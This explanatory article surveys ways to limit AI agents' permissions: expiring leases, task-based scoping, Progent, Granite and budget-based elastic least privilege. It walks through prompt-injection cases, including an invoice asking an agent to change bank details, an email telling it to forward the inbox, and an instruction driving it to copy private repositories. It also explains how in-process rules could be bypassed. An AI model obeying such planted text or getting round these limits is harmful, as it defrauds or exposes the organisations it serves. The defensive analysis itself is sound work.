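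Emergency permissions need an exception from the removal of unused permissions. A company may go ten years without restoring its systems from a backup, so the permission to do so will appear unused in the logs. If a tool removes it, the company will discover the loss only when it needs to restore its systems. Such permissions can stay with a separate identity that someone has to unlock. It helps to disable other unused permissions for a while before deleting them, as Kubernetes does with old tokens.

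An engineer can look for rare operations in a conventional program's code, whereas an AI agent has no code that would reveal a yearly task. Even for conventional programs, this method isn't fully reliable. Moazen and colleagues recorded the permissions that ready-made actions used in 39 GitHub workflow jobs and compared them with a published list based on analysis of the actions' code. The list covered 123 of the 178 cases and matched the observed permissions in 105. In some of the others, it lacked a permission that the action had used, so a policy based on the list would have broken the job.

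### Letting permissions expire

If nobody acts on the tool's draft, the agent keeps everything. With an expiry date, the agent loses a permission unless somebody acts.

The simplest version is a short-lived token. Parkinson and colleagues point out that GitHub lets an application obtain a token that lasts an hour and works only for named repositories and permissions. A thief can't use such a token for long. But if the program can fetch a new token every hour, the permission behind it is still a standing one. The accounts-payable agent's tokens have expired every hour since launch, but the agent had gained 25 permissions by October.

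A lease puts the time limit on the permission itself. In just-in-time elevation, a common form of lease, the identity starts without the permission, requests it when necessary and loses it at a set time. Parkinson and colleagues note that commercial products grant these requests automatically, grant them after approval or refuse them, depending on the role or its sensitivity.

If the administrator had assigned the "supplier administrator" role for one hour in March, the foreign invoice would have gone through and the next one would have failed. By the third failure, somebody would probably have asked what these invoices had in common and granted the one permission they needed, which was to read the foreign register. The drawback would have been three interruptions.

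A role that an agent holds for one hour a week is available for 52 of the year's 8,760 hours, or 0.6% of the time. This protects well against someone who steals an idle credential, unless the thief can also request elevation. It does little against a false invoice that misleads the agent during that hour. Parkinson and colleagues observe that a disclosure can take seconds, so when misuse can't be undone, they would require approval for each use or ban the permission outright. Expiry can also take effect late, because systems cache tokens and finish requests already under way.

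In the accumulation model for access reviews, leases would remove all the excess in every cycle if nobody renewed an unneeded permission. In practice, if the finance manager received a quarterly list of fifty expiring permissions with a button to renew them all, he or she might renew them all, and little would change. But permissions that nobody decided on would lapse. In the telecommunications company's review, managers revoked 887 permissions and left 3,461 undecided. Under leases, the company would have removed all 4,348, almost five times as many. Some of these employees would have needed their access and asked for it back, but when a program loses access it needs, somebody has to notice that it has failed.

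### Working out permissions for each task

Expiry limits how long an agent holds a permission, but the agent may have started with the wrong permissions. Companies assign people permissions by role because no administrator can adjust them for every task. An agent's task, however, usually arrives as text, which software can read before the agent starts.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a system that grants a permission only if it passes three checks:

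1. The role of the user's department includes it.
2. A classifier, a small language model trained on example tasks, predicts that this task needs it.
3. It doesn't complete a forbidden combination, such as reading a database and sending web requests, unless company policy allows that department to do both.

The test used 100 tasks from a fictional company with six departments. Noyan weighted 15 permissions by risk at 3, 2 or 1, so an agent with all of them had a total weight of 31. The role check alone removed 27.9% of this weight on average, adding the classifier raised the figure to 84.4%, and the third check removed nothing more.

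This measure counts every removal as a gain, even when the task needed the permission, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. With the role check and the classifier together, 23% of tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. Little excess remained, about 0.53 of the 4.85 units an agent kept on average.

A different classifier would make fewer errors of one kind but more of the other. At one common setting, the trained classifier denied a needed permission in 21% of tasks and granted an unneeded one in 23%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given six examples, denied a needed permission in 11% of tasks but granted an unneeded one in 42%. No version met both conditions that Noyan had set for a deployable system before the experiment: denying needed permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks, and a precision of at least 0.90, meaning that about nine in ten granted permissions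 are needed.

Noyan also tested the forbidden combinations without the classifier, as if an attacker had bypassed it. The rules reduced the weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% to 31% of their legitimate tasks. The worst result came from a rule that removes web requests from any agent that can read uploaded files. Every department's role includes reading uploaded files, so the rule blocked 28 of the data department's 90 tasks, none of which needed both permissions. Noyan concludes that such a rule should apply when an agent tries to use the second permission, but hasn't tested that version.

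All the tasks were legitimate and no agent carried them out, so the results don't show how many tasks an agent would complete or how many attacks would fail. The system also relies on the task description being trustworthy. If the accounts-payable agent's task description included the invoice, an outsider could write "please also update our bank details" in the invoice and make this look like part of the task. The company could avoid this by having its own software write a short description, such as "process invoice 4711 from the packaging supplier", and keeping the invoice away from the classifier.

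### Progent and changes during a task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, tested their system against attacks. They also addressed a problem with fixed permissions, which is that an agent may learn what it needs only after it has started. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice, and nobody can tell which tools the list requires until the agent has read the email.

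1. Before the agent starts, a language model writes a policy from the user's request alone. In the example, the policy allows only a search for Alice's email.
2. Ordinary software checks each tool call and its details against the policy, and blocks any call that no rule allows.
3. When a tool returns new information, the language model can propose a new policy.
4. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, determines whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one didn't. If not, the new policy takes effect at once. Otherwise, it needs approval.

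If *A(P)* is the set of calls that a policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* takes effect without approval only when:

**A(P′) ⊆ A(P)**

Alice's list includes sending the user a summary of recent emails on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent needs approval to read emails and post to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the policy can narrow automatically to allow posts only to that name. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Sending email would require a new permission, which can't be added to the policy unless somebody approves it.

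On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks with hidden malicious instructions, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed ordinary tasks about as often with Progent as without it.

These results provide little evidence about the approval step, because Progent approved every expansion automatically in the tests to imitate a careless user. Most of the protection came from the initial policy, which by itself reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded.

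*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that malicious text in a tool's output may lead Progent to relax its own limits. The solver addresses this problem if a careful person decides whether to allow expansions, but not if Progent approves them automatically. Even a careful person may find the decision hard, because in the example both the legitimate and malicious requests come from the text of an email.

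Only 6% of policy updates needed approval, but one task can involve many updates. If every task had ten, each with an independent 6% chance of needing approval, about 46% of tasks would interrupt someone (1 − 0.94¹⁰).

Progent also can't stop misuse of a permission that the task needs. A policy could restrict the accounts-payable agent to drafting payments to the account on file, but an inflated invoice from a real supplier would still get through. On ASB, most of the remaining successful attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. The main tests used GPT-4o, an old model, and Progent helps newer models less because they resist more attacks without it. With Claude Sonnet 4, Progent cut the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

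The agent also has to be unable to change or bypass any such limit. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular open-source agents and found that all of them enforced file-access rules at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text. An attacker who took control of that code might also be able to bypass the rules.

### Separate limits for each step of a workflow

Even permissions limited to one task can be broader than each step needs. Every step in a GitHub workflow job can use all of the job's permissions. In one workflow that Moazen and colleagues describe, three steps check the text files in a proposed code change. Only the last step needs write permission, to comment on the proposal, but the step that lists the changed files has it too. An attacker who took over that step could use it to approve their own code.

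This is a realistic danger. In March 2025, an attacker compromised the action that lists the changed files in this workflow and made it print credentials to the logs, affecting an estimated 23,000 repositories.

Moazen and colleagues built Granite to limit the permissions of individual workflow steps. Each step receives a temporary identifier instead of the real workflow token and sends its requests through a separate controller. If the step's permissions allow a request, the controller replaces the identifier with the real token and forwards the request to GitHub. The limits can also depend on what started the workflow, since the same action may need permission to read a proposed change in one case and no permissions in another.

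Granite blocked all ten attacks that the researchers built, including attempts to read the real token or reuse another step's identifier. Jobs in the security test averaged six steps, one of which needed write access, so Granite removed write access from about 83% of the steps that had it. In a separate compatibility test of 48 jobs, 39 worked both with and without Granite, and eight failed both ways because of unrelated faults. The remaining job failed only with Granite, which by design does not provide a connection that the job could have used to escape its container.

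Steps took 7.9% longer on average, which few developers would notice. Setting Granite up is a larger burden. A project has to run workflows on its own machines, because it can't modify GitHub's machines as Granite requires. Somebody also has to watch each workflow run, then review and approve the permissions that Granite records. As with other methods based on use, a step that later takes a rare path may lack a permission it needs, although Granite logs what it refuses.

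Granite protects only the workflow token, so a step can still misuse other secrets that the job gives it. A malicious step can also alter a file that a later step with write permission then saves to the repository.

### Charging agents for the permissions they hold

None of these systems gives an agent a reason to hold fewer permissions than it is allowed. Parkinson and colleagues propose *elastic least privilege*, which gives agents a reason by making them pay for each additional permission for as long as they hold it.

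The idea of pricing access is older than AI agents. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, suggested measuring employees' access to secrets in risk tokens. One token would represent the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance view one document on screen for a day. Designers of later schemes worried that constant decisions about cost would burden people, and that employees would use up their budgets just before they expired. Software can compare prices constantly, but it has no inherent incentive to save, so in the proposal an issuer outside the agent hands out credentials and enforces the budget.

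| Term | Meaning | In the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | What the agent always holds, free of charge | Read the public issues of two repositories |
| Envelope | The most it can obtain without a change of policy | Read and write the code of 50 repositories and propose changes |
| Ceiling | What no budget can buy | Deletion, administrative changes and any combination that breaks the Rule of Two |
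| Lease | The time limit on each addition | At most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing |
| Budget | Units that pay for additions | Up to 600, refilled at 5 a minute |

When the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws everything above the baseline. The agent pays at this rate:

**cost per minute = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)**

Each permission above the baseline has a weight *w*, which is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises if the agent has made other requests recently, so a burst of requests soon becomes expensive. The multiplier *s* depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination:

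**s = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the combination already present)**

Under the Rule of Two, a session's multiplier is 1.5 if it has one of the three properties and 3 if it has two. The issuer refuses any request that would give a session all three.

In Parkinson and colleagues' example, a coding agent has to repair a failed build in a public repository. It can already read public issues, which anyone may write, so the session starts with one of the three properties. The agent requests permission to read the code, finds the fault after six minutes and then requests permission to write. Writing to a public repository adds a second property. Six minutes later, the agent finishes the repair and gives up both permissions.

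| Minutes | Held above the baseline | Cost per minute | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | Read the code | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 9 |
| 6 to 12 | Read and write the code | 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3) = 14 | 84 |
| Total | | | 93 |

The 1.22 is the factor *h* for the second request. If the agent had instead requested both permissions at the start and held them for 20 minutes, it would have accrued 12 units a minute, or 240 in total. Most of the difference comes from releasing the permissions early. An agent that requested both at the start but released them after 12 minutes would have accrued 144 units, so early release reduces the total by 96 and requesting in steps reduces it by another 51.

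The budget also limits how much an agent can hold, whatever it does. If exposure is the weight of each additional permission multiplied by the minutes the agent holds it, then over any period:

**total exposure ≤ budget at the start + refill rate × minutes + top-ups the owner approves**

With a full budget and no top-ups, exposure in one hour can't exceed 600 + 5 × 60, or 900, which equals write access to five repositories for the whole hour. The limit is often lower because the multipliers use up the budget faster. If two of the three properties are present throughout, the limit drops to 300.

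A second example shows that harm can be serious even when exposure is limited. A hidden instruction makes the agent request access to one private repository after another. The agent gets eight and holds each for 11 to 18 minutes before the budget runs out, long enough to copy them. The ceiling stops the agent from publishing the code. Because the agent has read both untrusted text and private code in this session, the issuer won't let it write to a public repository, even after its access to the private code has ended. The same rule would block a developer who legitimately wanted to move private code to a public project, unless the owner approved an exception.

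The guarantees hold only if every action the agent can take goes through the issuer. The wholesale company's ready-made tool server has its own key to the accounting system, so the agent could release payments through the server without using any of its budget. An attacker who controls the agent can also deliberately use up its budget to stop its legitimate work.

Parkinson and colleagues got the 93 and 240 units from a short simulation, using values they chose to illustrate the model, and they say it isn't an empirical result. No test has yet shown that the language model planning an agent's work would respond to such prices. In the tests that labelled tools with a "privilege cost", the labels alone mostly changed the order in which models tried the tools. Those labels weren't tied to a budget, however, and an agent that can run out of budget might behave differently. Parkinson and colleagues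 suggest comparing agents that see no prices, agents that receive only an instruction, agents that see prices without a budget, and agents with an enforced budget. If only the last group held fewer permissions, the benefit would come from enforcing the budget rather than from showing prices.

### Separate identities and named owners

All these methods work better if each agent has its own identity and someone responsible for it. For example, if an invoice agent shares an account with a nightly script and a lease on that account expires, no specific person is responsible for deciding whether to renew the lease.

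Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends four things:

- a dedicated identity for each agent, with a named owner and an explicit purpose
- roles based on the agent's tasks and limited to the resources and data it needs
- tool access that limits the agent to approved actions
- records that let the organisation reconstruct what happened

If the wholesale company had recorded the agent's purpose as "drafts payments for invoices", a reviewer would have had grounds to question its right to change bank details. A named owner helps only while that person stays in the job and understands the permissions.

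Microsoft's default is weaker than its advice. Its Conditional Access rules control when an identity can obtain a token. Microsoft warns that if a customer has no such rule for agents, the system allows every token request from an agent's identity by default. The agent's granted permissions still limit what it can do with the token, but nothing checks whether the organisation approved the agent.

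Separate identities don't always have separate credentials. In Microsoft's system, a "blueprint" holds the credentials, and the agent identities created from it hold the permissions. Compass Security points out that someone who steals a blueprint's credentials may be able to use all of its agents.

Under the Model Context Protocol's 2026 access rules, a program that connects to a tool server should request tokens with only the scopes it needs, and the server should specify which scopes an operation requires. If the server doesn't specify any at the start, the program requests every scope on the server's published list, which is supposed to contain only the minimum for basic use. If that list is too long, the program gets an overly broad token by default.

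When an operation needs another scope, the program requests a new token that covers the new scope and all the scopes it requested before. *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, by the software company WunderGraph, describes a test in which the server required only the current operation's scope and the program didn't keep its earlier scopes. Each new token lacked the previous token's scope, so the program kept requesting tokens in an endless loop. Keeping the earlier scopes prevents this, but permissions then accumulate during the work, because the rules describe how to add a scope but not how to give one back.

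These rules are optional. Tool servers that communicate over the web should follow them if they control access. Servers that run on the user's machine and communicate through standard input and output should take their credentials from their environment. A local server with one fixed, powerful key is therefore consistent with the standard.

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper, NIST proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The draft sets no requirements, including on who must own an agent. NIST (2026) invited comments on how to identify, authorise and audit agents, prove who was responsible for an action and limit prompt injection. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*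 (Galluzzo, 2026).

### When narrow permissions lead to broad ones

Each of these methods can interrupt legitimate work, and people who face too many refusals tend to grant broad access to avoid more of them. The administrator at the wholesale company did this after a single failed invoice. Asking for approval each time isn't a good alternative, since users of Claude Code accepted 93% of its permission prompts. If a classifier like Noyan's wrongly denied a permission on 23% of the accounts-payable agent's forty daily invoices, a clerk would get about nine requests a day and would soon want to give the agent permanent access.

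The company doesn't need a classifier for this agent, though, because the work is nearly the same every day. A small permanent set of permissions would cause few interruptions once the company had found what it left out in the first month. The objection is stronger for general-purpose agents, whose next task may need entirely different permissions.

Systems for such agents can ask for approval less often. Progent doesn't ask when permissions shrink. In Parkinson and colleagues' second example, the issuer combines requests for 22 private repositories into one question for the owner, who can see that this is a strange request for an agent summarising public issues. They propose that the issuer write the explanation from facts it holds, since an attacker may control what the agent writes. But a hurried owner could approve all 22 with one click, and nobody has yet tested whether owners make better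 decisions this way.

Being strict about only a few permissions also helps. In Noyan's test, three of the 15 permissions accounted for 58% of the unnecessary grants. Noyan then simulated replacing the classifier's decision on sending external email with a fixed list of allowed cases. This raised precision from 0.915 to 0.940 and reduced the share of tasks denied a needed permission from 21% to 18%. Shi and colleagues similarly let agents use harmless read-only tools freely on AgentDojo. The wholesale company could let its agent read every holiday calendar and concentrate its controls on bank details, purchase orders and the release of payments.

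Some people will still grant too much access when they are in a hurry. An expiry date limits how long the excess access lasts, provided that extending a broad grant takes more effort than requesting the one permission the work needs.
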